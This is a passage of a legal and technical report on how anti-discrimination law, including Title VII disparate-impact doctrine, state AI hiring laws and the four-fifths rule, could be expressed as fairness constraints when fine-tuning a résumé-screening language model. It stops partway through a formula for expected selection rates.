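# Translating anti-discrimination law into enforceable constraints on language model fine-tuning

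## What discrimination law forbids and what fine-tuning does

Anti-discrimination law limits the reasons for which employers, lenders, landlords and similar decision-makers may turn people away. In many settings it also limits the effects their rules may have on protected groups, meaning people who share a characteristic named in a discrimination statute, such as race or sex. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model to change how it behaves. When an organisation fine-tunes a model for work the law covers, somebody has to put the legal standard into a form that a training program can compute.

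Suppose an employer receives several thousand applications a year for supervisor jobs in its warehouses. It fine-tunes a language model to read each résumé, write a short summary for the hiring manager and recommend whether to interview the applicant. The recommendation is nearly an allocative decision, one that gives or withholds something (here, an interview), but the manager can overrule it. The summary is open-ended output, meaning free text rather than a yes or no. A lukewarm summary can also lead the manager to reject the applicant.

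### Two kinds of discrimination

Title VII is the main federal statute on job discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces it and publishes the amended text. *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* contains two prohibitions on employers. An employer may not refuse to hire, dismiss or otherwise discriminate against a person "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It also may not "limit, segregate, or classify" employees or applicants in a way that would deprive anyone of job opportunities because of one of those characteristics. Courts have built two doctrines on these similar prohibitions.

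Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, so in a hiring case the court must determine why the employer rejected the applicant. Employers seldom state an unlawful reason, so courts let applicants rely on circumstantial evidence. The textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* describes one version of this process, in which a rejected applicant first shows that she belongs to a protected group, that she was qualified, and that the job stayed open or went to someone outside the group. The employer must then offer a legitimate reason, and the applicant tries to prove that the reason is a pretext. Much of the argument is about what the employer would have done with the same application from a person of another race or sex. Under a provision that Congress added in 1991, it is enough that the characteristic was a motivating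 factor, even if the employer also had other reasons.

Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. The doctrine comes from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* Duke Power required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for any job above the lowest tier at its North Carolina plant. Black applicants finished high school and passed the tests at much lower rates than white applicants, after decades of unequal schooling in the state. According to *The Origins of Disparate Impact and How it Works*, an advocacy group's history of the doctrine, the company adopted the diploma rule in 1955, a year after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools, and added the tests on the day Title VII took effect.

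The appeals court in *Griggs* had found no racially discriminatory purpose, despite how damning those dates look, and the workers did not challenge that finding, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's later housing decision in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc* (2015). The justices in *Griggs* therefore considered only the effects. They held unanimously that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that Duke Power had violated it because the company could not show that diplomas or test scores were related to performance in the jobs.

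A fine-tuned model can reproduce the *Griggs* facts without anyone at the firm intending it. If recruiters have tended to pass over people with gaps in their employment, a model trained on the recruiters' choices will probably do the same. If women in the applicant pool have more such gaps, the model will recommend fewer of them, even though nobody mentioned sex.

Some judges think *Griggs* was wrong. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in the Texas case, called its foundation "made of sand". He argued that both prohibitions use the words "because of", which ordinarily refer to a reason and not a result. This is a serious argument about the 1964 text, but it has less force for hiring today, since Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The argument is stronger under statutes where the doctrine rests mainly on judicial interpretation, such as the Fair Housing Act, to which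 the Court extended disparate impact by only five votes to four.

### The three steps of an impact case

The 1991 amendment also settled what each side has to prove and in what order. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) illustrates this with a stockroom employer that hires only people at least six feet tall.

The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. That is easy for the height rule, which excludes far more women than men. The plaintiff generally compares the people selected with those qualified and available for the job, not with the population at large. The difference must also be large enough to matter. Courts typically look for a difference with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, and the EEOC uses a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that compares the groups' selection rates.

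The burden then passes to the employer, which must show business necessity: that the practice is job-related for the position in question and serves a legitimate need. Perhaps stockroom workers have to reach high shelves. Title VII defines "demonstrates" as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion, so the employer has to bring evidence and convince the court with it. (It can also win at this point by showing that the practice did not cause the disparity at all.)

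If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a practice that would serve the same need with a smaller disparity. In the stockroom, the alternative might be providing a step stool.

So a disparity alone is not unlawful. Title VII expressly does not require an employer to prefer any group because its workforce is out of balance with the population. In the Texas case, the state allocated tax credits for low-income housing, and the trial court found that it had approved 49.7% of the proposed non-elderly units in areas where less than 10% of residents were white, compared with 37.4% in areas where at least 90% were. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, but warned that a claim based on a statistical disparity must fail unless the plaintiff can point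 to a policy that causes it. The majority reasoned that without this requirement, defendants would adopt racial quotas to protect themselves, and that quotas raise constitutional problems of their own.

The first step, identifying the "particular" practice, is hard to apply to the résumé model. The practice might be the written summary, the recommendation, the manager's habit of following the recommendation, or the choice of training examples months earlier. Title VII lets a plaintiff treat a whole decision process as one practice when its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis", and a lawyer could argue that a neural network fits that description, but the point is far from settled. As *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* observes, the requirement developed around written tests, and it is unclear what a plaintiff should identify inside a statistical model that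 uses many features.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

Given a prompt $x$ (here a résumé plus instructions), a language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible response $y$ (a summary and a recommendation). Engineers call the rule $\pi$ the policy. In the Texas case, a "policy" is something a defendant adopts, such as a scoring system for tax credits. Below, "policy" always means the language model.

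Tuning commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning. The employer gathers résumés and responses it considers good, perhaps summaries by its most experienced recruiters, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make those responses more likely. The model learns to imitate the recruiters' blind spots as well as their skill.

The next stage uses preference data. People look at two responses to the same résumé and mark the one they prefer. From many such pairs the employer trains a reward model, a second model that gives each response a score $r(x,y)$. The usual recipe fits the scores so that

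$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean an even chance that a person prefers either response, and a lead of two points means a chance of about 88%. The training program then adjusts the policy to earn high scores:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

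The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses over the training prompts. In the second, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new probabilities have drifted from the old ones, averaged over prompts. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Without the penalty, training tends to find strange text that the reward model scores highly but no person would want to read.

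Direct preference optimization has the same objective but doesn't require a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, making the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one than it was under the starting model.

This objective has no term for protected groups. The reward model scores one response at a time, but a disparity exists only across many responses. Each of a thousand summaries may be defensible on its own even if together they favour men. Better preference labels might shrink the gap, but an average of individual scores cannot express a limit on it. To set a limit, the employer has to measure the gap across many applicants and use that measurement in training.

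### A test, a penalty, a constraint and a duty

Suppose the employer chooses a simple measure, $g(\pi)$, which is the difference between the share of men and the share of women whom the model recommends for interview. The employer could use this number in several ways, and people who talk about "requiring" a model to be fair often conflate them.

It could tune the model as above and then test it on résumés held out from training. The test might show that the model recommends 30% of the men and 21% of the women, a gap of nine percentage points. That result is useful, but the test does not change the model.

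It could put a penalty into the training loss. Let $f(\pi)$ be the fine-tuning objective with its sign reversed, so that lower is better. The training program now minimises

$$f(\pi) + c\, g(\pi)$$

for some fixed coefficient $c$. Or it could impose a constraint, which states a limit $\epsilon$ outright:

$$\text{minimise } f(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(\pi) \le \epsilon.$$

These two are equivalent for convex problems, because for any given $\epsilon$ some value of $c$ gives the same answer. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and the equivalence can fail badly. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show this with a trigonometry problem. The task is to choose an angle between 0 and 90 degrees that makes its cosine as small as possible while keeping its sine no higher than some limit. The right answer is the angle whose sine equals the limit,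 but the penalised version never finds it. With $c$ below 1, the solution jumps to 90 degrees, where the sine exceeds the limit. With $c$ above 1, it jumps to 0, where the sine is lower than it needs to be and the cosine is as large as possible.

A toy example shows only that the failure can happen. Another experiment by Ramirez and colleagues comes closer to hiring. They trained a classifier under the requirement that its average predicted probability for one class be at least 70%, which resembles a condition on a selection rate. None of the penalty coefficients they tried hit the target, but a constrained method, the Lagrangian approach, did so across a wide range of settings. It replaces the fixed coefficient with one that rises during training while the model violates the limit and falls when there is room to spare. Tuning penalties also takes a lot of compute. When they replicated an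 experiment on shrinking a neural network to half its size, they needed seven complete training runs to find a workable coefficient.

Their argument about accountability matters more for legal purposes. A limit of three percentage points is in the same units as the gap, so an outsider can check whether the model meets it and can see that raising it to six relaxes the requirement. An engineer who lowers a penalty coefficient from 0.4 to 0.2 also relaxes the requirement, but can call the change routine tuning because outsiders can't interpret the coefficient. The $\beta$ term in the ordinary fine-tuning objective is a fixed penalty too, which is acceptable because no one has promised a specific limit on drift. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences like this one. They also concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that a model may satisfy a constraint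 on its training data but violate it on new data.

A stated limit also has a legal drawback. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* treats the ban on selection quotas as one of the few fairly bright lines in this area, and suggests that it corresponds roughly to the difference between techniques that enforce parity and those that only penalise disparity. On that view, a stated limit makes a constraint easier to audit but also makes it look more like a quota. The chapter cautions that technical distinctions rarely match legal ones exactly, and a ceiling on a gap is not obviously the same as a required number of hires. Still, the stricter formula may not be legally safer.

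A legal duty binds the employer, not the policy, and it contains no $\epsilon$. A rule of "no gap above three points" is therefore laxer than the law in some cases and stricter in others. An employer whose model keeps the gap under three points can still lose a discrimination case, for instance by marking down particular applicants because of their race and offsetting the effect on the gap elsewhere. Under Title VII, business necessity is no defence to intentional discrimination. But a nine-point gap can be lawful if the recommendations track what the job needs and no one can point to a better way of making them.

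### Judging afterwards, fixing beforehand

Courts review a hiring practice after an employer has used it. American regulators do not review employment practices in advance the way they review new drugs, and judges care more about how an employer reached its decisions than about the statistics of the results. A training program, by contrast, must have a computable function $g$ and a numerical limit $\epsilon$ on its value before the first training step.

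When a model is fine-tuned, much of what a court would ask about is still unknown. The disparity depends on who applies, and a screening tool that passed broad testing may behave differently on one employer's applicants. Our employer might tune its model to a three-point gap on last year's résumés, then advertise in two new cities and find an eight-point gap. Business necessity depends on the job, which the warehouse may reorganise. The less discriminatory alternative may be a model that a plaintiff's expert builds two years later. The law sets no fixed size at which a gap counts as a disparity, but whoever configures the training has to choose one, usually before anyone has applied.

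## Which laws apply to a language model, and to whom

The main federal discrimination statutes cover decisions about jobs, homes, credit and federally funded services. They do not mention language models, but a model comes under one of them when somebody uses it to make or shape such a decision. Title VII applies to the warehouse employer's résumé screener. The Fair Housing Act would apply if a landlord tuned the same base model to sort rental applications, and neither statute would apply if a student used it to polish a cover letter.

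A limit on the gap between groups is mainly a response to disparate-impact law. Since April 2025, the federal government has been giving up its own enforcement of that law. Anyone who justifies such a limit as a legal duty therefore has to check that the duty still exists and that it applies to whoever trains the model.

### Where the effects rules come from

A rule about effects can rest on the text of a federal statute, a court's interpretation of a statute, or an agency regulation. An agency can repeal its own regulation, but it can only argue against the statutory text or the court's interpretation.

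Disparate impact claims have the firmest legal basis under Title VII, because Congress added disparate impact to its text in 1991. The text of the Americans with Disabilities Act also supports such claims, since its definition of discrimination includes selection criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" people with disabilities.

The Fair Housing Act has no such explicit provision. In 2015, a Supreme Court majority found the rule in a clause that forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race or another protected characteristic. The majority read that phrase as referring to consequences. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act has a comparable clause, and the Court recognised claims based on effects under it in 2005. Courts disagree about whether job applicants, as well as existing employees, can bring those claims. HR Dive reports that the full Seventh and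 Eleventh Circuits have ruled against applicants, while a federal district court in California ruled for them in 2017.

It is harder to say whether credit law prohibits discriminatory effects as well as intentional discrimination. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex, age and several other characteristics. In 1977 the Federal Reserve Board interpreted the Act to cover effects, relying on the legislative history of amendments passed the year before, and some lower courts followed. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. On June 12, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) that the Act covers only intentional discrimination. Its main argument is that the Supreme Court has found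 an effects rule in statutes that don't explicitly provide for one only when they had a catch-all clause about results, which the credit statute lacks.

That is a decent argument, though it runs against a good deal of practice. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* reports that Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in 2024 that every district and appellate court to face the issue had accepted these claims. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that those courts either didn't analyse the question or relied on legislative history. It also discloses that it advised in 2018 that the broader reading was reasonable. At that time, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges must now look for the best reading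 rather than a permissible one. Of the effects claims a lender faces, this is probably the one courts are most likely to reject. Mortgage lenders would benefit less from that, because the Fair Housing Act also covers home loans.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers organisations that receive federal money, such as hospitals and universities. In 2001 the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that individuals cannot sue under it over discriminatory effects alone. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) explains that the ruling left agency enforcement as the only way to pursue such claims.

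| Statute | Decisions covered | Source of the effects rule | Can individuals sue over effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Employment | Text, since 1991 | Yes |
| Fair Housing Act | Housing and home loans | Supreme Court ruling, 2015 | Yes |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit | 1977 agency interpretation and some lower-court rulings | Disputed |
| Title VI | Federally funded programs | Agency regulations | No, since 2001 |

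### The federal retreat

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on April 23, 2025, sets a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. According to Banks and colleagues, the order also directs agencies to reconsider pending cases and consent decrees that rely on the doctrine, and to explore whether federal law can override state versions of the doctrine.

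On January 27, 2025, the EEOC took down its 2023 guidance explaining that the adverse-impact framework applies to algorithmic hiring tools (Chang 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). On December 10, 2025, the Justice Department repealed the effects provisions of its Title VI regulations, reasoning that Title VI bars only intentional discrimination. Because of *Sandoval*, private lawsuits cannot replace the department's enforcement of those provisions. The Office of Legal Counsel issued its credit opinion in June 2026, three days after a separate opinion that called the EEOC's disparate-impact guidance under Title VII unconstitutional.

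On August 7, 2026, the FTC announced that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims under the credit statute or Section 5 of the FTC Act, the general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It will still pursue creditors who discriminate intentionally. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026) notes that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had already taken related steps.

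The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* argues that the only reliable protection against an impact claim is to balance outcomes across every protected group. An employer that tunes a model to keep the gap between men and women under three points is doing roughly what the statement says the doctrine pushes people to do. This argument overstates the law, since business necessity can justify a large gap. The statement acknowledges that defence but argues that it often gives little protection in practice, so cautious firms act as if it did not exist. That may well be true of cautious firms, and a three-point limit set without any study of what the job requires would be a good example.

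The EEOC is also withdrawing the document that engineers most often borrow from. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, issued in 1978, contain the four-fifths rule and explain how an employer can show that a selection test is job-related. In October 2026, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency had sent their rescission to the White House for review. The government's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Other agencies could keep applying the guidelines under the plan, according to the EEOC's summary. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for federal hiring, has already stopped applying them. It announced on July 31 that it was removing references to the guidelines, which it called unlawful (OPM 2026).

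The retreat is not fully coordinated. On June 24, 2026, two weeks after the Office of Legal Counsel condemned the guidelines, the White House's regulatory office renewed its approval of their record-keeping requirements until June 2029. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, told federal contractors to keep collecting applicants' demographic data.

### What the agencies cannot repeal

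None of this changes the text of Title VII. An Office of Legal Counsel opinion is advice within the executive branch, and Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the Title VII opinion binds only the EEOC, which requested it. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) warns employers that they can still lose disparate-impact cases under Title VII, and predicts that defendants will borrow the Justice Department's arguments. Rejected applicants can still sue as before, though the legal position would change a great deal if a court accepted those arguments.

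The loss of the agencies still matters because an applicant turned down by the warehouse's screener sees only one rejection, while a federal investigator can demand the records of several thousand applicants. A private plaintiff has to file a plausible complaint before obtaining those records, even though the records are the evidence. Banks and colleagues note that impact cases had become scarce even before the present administration. The employer's legal duty is therefore as strong as it was in 2024, but it is less likely to be enforced.

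### States and cities

State law partly fills the gap, but states differ on the most important question here, which is whether a plaintiff must prove intent or only a discriminatory effect.

California's regulations on automated hiring systems, in force since October 2025, apply the state's existing bans on both intentional discrimination and practices with discriminatory effects to these systems. They also make evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim or a defence. Employers there therefore have good reason to measure the gap between groups in their models' recommendations, although the regulations set no maximum.

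An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, bars employers from using AI in hiring, promotion and similar decisions if the use has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. It also bars them from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025 that cover employment, housing and lending. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* contrasts the federal order with recent moves in New Jersey and New York.

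Texas's AI statute, also in force since January 2026, instead forbids people to develop or deploy a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and provides that a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove that intent. It explicitly covers developers, but gives them almost no reason to adopt a limit on gaps between groups. A developer that never measures those gaps is probably no worse off under the law than one that does.

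Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have had an independent auditor check it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary that compares selection rates across groups. The law doesn't set a passing score. If the warehouse employer's audit showed that the model selected women at 0.7 times the rate of men, Local Law 144 would let the employer publish that figure and keep using the model, but a plaintiff could use the figure as evidence in a Title VII case.

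Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful differences in impact. The state has since abandoned that approach. According to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026), the original rules had been repealed by July. A revised Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*. Colorado's ordinary discrimination law still covers employers and landlords who use AI.

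### The federal case against steering a model

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC published its proposed answer in July 2026 and took comments until the end of that month. It argues that a company deceives its customers if it quietly steers a model toward an aim other than the one they expect. According to the announcement (FTC, 2026), federal law impliedly overrides a state law to the extent that the two conflict, and Colorado's Act is the leading example.

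This proposal could matter more to people who fine-tune models than any of the repeals. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* observes that the proposal's theory extends deception law from what companies claim about their products to how they design and optimise them. It could therefore cover group constraints, which change how a model is optimised. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) adds that, under the proposal, complying with anti-discrimination law would not excuse undisclosed steering.

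Disclosure may be a defense, however. Under the proposed text, reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company may avoid deception by describing its model's aims truthfully. That makes the deception theory much weaker for hiring tools. A vendor could tell employers that its screener limits the gap in interview recommendations to three points, and many would see that as a reason to buy it. An employer that tunes a model for its own recruiters has no customer to mislead about it.

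The proposal also assumes that the unconstrained output is the accurate one. That is often reasonable for questions of fact, but the warehouse model imitates recruiters, who may have misjudged who would make a good supervisor. If they undervalued women with gaps in their employment, a constraint that raises those women's scores could make the model better at predicting job performance. The effect has to be measured, and sometimes the constraint will make predictions worse.

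The FTC's power to override state law this way is doubtful. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, told the Commission that the proposal exceeds its authority under Section 5 and that it cannot displace state AI laws when Congress has not done so. EFF also argued that letting the federal government judge which AI outputs are accurate would violate the First Amendment. The Commission wrote in a footnote to its August statement on disparate impact that the statement does not pre-empt state or local law, but then warned that obeying those laws will not necessarily prevent an FTC action. Together, the proposal and the statement could reasonably confuse a vendor in Illinois.

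### Europe

European Union law has banned indirect discrimination, its name for disparate impact, for decades. Under the EU's equality directives, a neutral rule is unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Whether a less harmful alternative exists is therefore part of the justification, whereas US law treats it as a separate step that the plaintiff usually has to prove. The directives cover employment broadly, but their coverage elsewhere depends on the characteristic. In access to goods and services, EU law protects against discrimination by race and sex but mostly not by age or religion, though national law may go further.

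The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone has been harmed. It classes AI used for recruitment or for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system (roughly, the developer) must examine its training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. The directives apply in the meantime.

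A company that fine-tunes another firm's general-purpose model into a résumé screener may be a provider as well as a deployer, because under the Act a firm that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If the warehouse employer had been in Rotterdam, it would probably have become a provider on the day it started using its tuned model.

### Developer or deployer: *Mobley v. Workday*

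American statutes mostly place the duty on the deployer, meaning the employer, landlord or creditor that uses the model, but often only the developer can practically change it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California is considering whether the developer can be liable too.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. He relied on Title VII's definition of "employer," which includes "any agent" of an employer.

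Judge Rita Lin let that theory proceed in July 2024. Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a summary of the order, records that she dismissed the intentional discrimination claims and rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency. On the agent question, Lin accepted that Workday's software did more than apply the employers' criteria by rote, because it allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others. She contrasted it with a spreadsheet program, whose maker would not be liable if an employer used it to sort workers by birth date and exclude everyone over forty.

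In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged forty or over to join a nationwide age-discrimination claim, after Workday disclosed that its system had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period. In 2026 Workday argued unsuccessfully that the age statute gives applicants no effects claim. Law360's running docket of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, reported on July 6 that Lin had refused to let Workday appeal that ruling early. On June 22 Lin had also allowed the claims under California law to proceed because Workday has its headquarters there. Many AI developers are based in California, so the state's effects rules could also apply to them in disputes about jobs elsewhere.

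In another decision on that docket, reported on June 1, the court sided with Workday, holding that attorney-client privilege protects its bias-testing data and that the company need not hand the data over. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The rulings against the company concern which claims may go forward.

The weak point in the agent theory is control. In common law an agent acts subject to the principal's control, and an employer cannot see inside a vendor's model or direct it. Chang replies that the right to control is enough, even if the employer seldom uses it. Employers keep the power to reconfigure features, audit results, overrule a rejection or cancel the contract. But any business can cancel its electricity contract, and nobody thinks the supplier is its agent. Chang therefore relies mainly on a different test, which is how much of the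 decision the employer has handed over.

On that test, a vendor whose system rejects people before a human looks at them is an agent, and one that supplies a searchable database is not. A vendor whose system makes recommendations falls in between. If recruiters almost never overrule the recommendations, Chang would treat the vendor as if it had made the decision itself. This distinction seems sensible, and the July 2024 order supports it, but it is one scholar's account of one trial court's preliminary rulings. The test also makes a developer's liability depend on how its customers behave. The same screener could make its vendor an agent at a warehouse where managers approve every recommendation, but not at a warehouse where managers read the résumés themselves.

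If the warehouse employer downloads a model with public weights and tunes it in-house, Chang argues that the model's publisher is not an agent, because the employer delegated nothing to it, and that the whole duty stays with the employer. A specialist vendor that tunes and hosts the screener is in Workday's position. A company whose general chatbot a recruiter occasionally consults is further from being an agent. Chang compares it with OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that OpenAI won on summary judgment in 2025. On Chang's reading, the journalist who wrote the prompt and judged the answer remained the decision-maker.

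A company that builds a model and uses it on its own workers is both developer and deployer, so it has no vendor to blame, and the question of whether a vendor acted as the employer's agent does not arise. Employers are beginning to face suits over their own use of AI. Banks and colleagues cite *Mobley* and *Does 1 Through 26 v. Meta Platforms* as workplace-discrimination cases involving AI. Twenty-six anonymous plaintiffs filed the Meta case in the same federal district as *Mobley* on July 13, 2026.

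California's October 2025 regulations already adopt a version of the agent theory. They define an agent to include anyone who acts for an employer "to exercise a function traditionally exercised by the employer", including through an automated system. A vendor that screens Californian applicants can therefore be liable there even if the federal argument fails.

### Whether any law requires a constraint in training

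None of these laws requires a developer to train a model under a group constraint. Title VII and the effects rules in California, Illinois and New Jersey concern the results of a practice in use, and an employer may reach an acceptable result however it likes, including by not using a model. New York City requires a measurement. Illinois's ban on ZIP-code proxies limits what information a model may use but does not limit the remaining gap between groups.

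The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a constraint on training, because its duties apply to the development of the system, but the relevant duty concerns the data. A provider that finds few women's résumés among its training examples might satisfy the duty by adding more, without including any term for sex in the training objective. The "appropriate measures" in the Act could include a constraint but do not have to. Because nobody can examine a language model's pretraining data thoroughly, a provider might argue that limiting the model's behaviour is more effective than cleaning the text.

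A court could perhaps order such a constraint as a remedy, or a defendant could accept one in a settlement. Federal agencies are unlikely to ask for such terms soon, because Executive Order 14281 tells them to reconsider consent decrees that rest on disparate impact. Contracts are a more promising route. Workday has more than ten thousand business customers, and Chang notes that it already negotiates with them over who pays if a claim succeeds. An employer that remains liable for a vendor's model has good reason to ask for a stated maximum gap, measured on its own applicants, and to make the vendor pay when the model exceeds it.

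## Turning the adverse-impact ratio into a formula

An employer that wants to limit group differences, through a vendor's contract or its own training program, needs a number. Engineers usually start with 0.8, from the four-fifths rule. The EEOC is moving to withdraw the guidelines that contain the rule, but New York City's bias audits still include the ratio the rule is based on.

### What the regulation says

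Under 29 CFR 1607.4(D) (EEOC, 2024), federal enforcement agencies will "generally" see evidence of adverse impact when the selection rate of any race, sex or ethnic group is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. They generally will not when it is above four-fifths. The agencies explained the calculation in a set of questions and answers, the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*. The employer calculates each group's selection rate, divides it by the highest group's rate and checks whether any result is below 0.8.

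Suppose the warehouse employer's model recommends 300 of 1,000 applicants in group A for interview and 220 of 1,000 in group B. The selection rates are $q_A = 0.30$ and $q_B = 0.22$, so the adverse-impact ratio is 0.73 and the gap is eight percentage points. To see whether chance could easily produce such a gap, a statistician divides it by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{q_A - q_B}{\sqrt{\bar q\,(1-\bar q)\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}$$

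Here $\bar q$ is the overall selection rate (0.26), and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of applicants in each group. Courts typically look for significance at the 5% level, which corresponds to a $z$ of about 2. In this case $z$ is about 4.1, and chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly once in 20,000 tries.

With 30 of 100 and 22 of 100, the ratio is still 0.73 and the gap still eight points, but $z$ falls to about 1.3. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

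Under the regulation, a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. A ratio above 0.8 may count if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". If the employer recommended 30% of 3,000 men and 26% of 3,000 women, the ratio would be 0.87, but the difference would be statistically significant, with $z$ about 3.5.

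A formula that contains only selection rates misses two further exceptions, both concerning who applies. First, the regulation excuses a low ratio when special recruiting has made the pool atypical. Suppose the employer advertises heavily to group B and attracts 500 more applicants, most of them inexperienced, of whom the model recommends 30. It now recommends more people from group B than before, but the ratio drops from 0.73 to 0.56. Second, a good ratio may not help an employer that has discouraged members of one group from applying.

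Constraining $z$ instead of the ratio would make the allowed gap depend on the size of the test, because $z$ grows with the number of applicants even when the gap stays the same. At these selection rates, a limit of 1.96 allows a gap of about 12 points when the employer tests the model on 100 résumés per group, and about half a point when it uses 50,000. An employer could meet the limit just by testing the model on fewer résumés. The significance test is better for deciding whether a measured gap is real than for deciding how large a gap to allow.

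### An inequality for training

The rule requires $q_B / q_A \ge 0.8$ when group A has the highest rate. Multiplying both sides by $q_A$ and rearranging gives

$$0.8\,q_A - q_B \le 0.$$

In the example, the left side is $0.24 - 0.22 = 0.02$. This is the size of the violation, and it means group B is 20 recommendations short per 1,000 applicants.

The two forms agree whenever $q_A$ is above zero, but the linear form is much easier to optimise. The ratio is undefined if the model recommends nobody from group A, and it is sensitive to small changes when the model recommends few. At rates of 3% and 2.2%, a small change in $q_A$ moves the ratio ten times as much as it does at 30% and 22%. In the linear form, the same change in $q_A$ always has the same effect.

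The linear form can also be averaged across batches without distorting the result. Training programs process data in small batches, so they estimate the constraint from a few applicants at a time. Suppose the model recommends 10 of 50 applicants from each group in one batch, then 20 of 50 from group A and 12 of 50 from group B in the next. The batch ratios are 1.0 and 0.6, which average 0.8, so the model appears to pass. But over both batches the rates are 30% and 22%, so the true ratio is 0.73. The linear violations are −0.04 and 0.08, which average 0.02, the same value as for both batches combined.

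The group with the highest rate can change during training. A program can handle this by imposing the inequality on every ordered pair of groups, which includes every comparison with the top group, whichever group that is. The guidelines' record-keeping rules list five racial and ethnic categories, which gives 20 inequalities, plus two for sex.

The remaining obstacle is that a yes-or-no recommendation gives no useful gradient for training. A gradient measures how a small change in each parameter would change the quantity of interest, and training uses it to improve the model. A tiny change in the parameters usually flips nobody's recommendation, so the selection rate doesn't move and the gradient is zero. When a recommendation does flip, the rate jumps and the gradient is undefined.

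The standard remedy is to replace each decision with its probability. Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ recommends the applicant with résumé $x$. The expected selection rate for group A is the average of these probabilities,

$$\tilde q_A(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i \in A} p_\theta(x_i),$$

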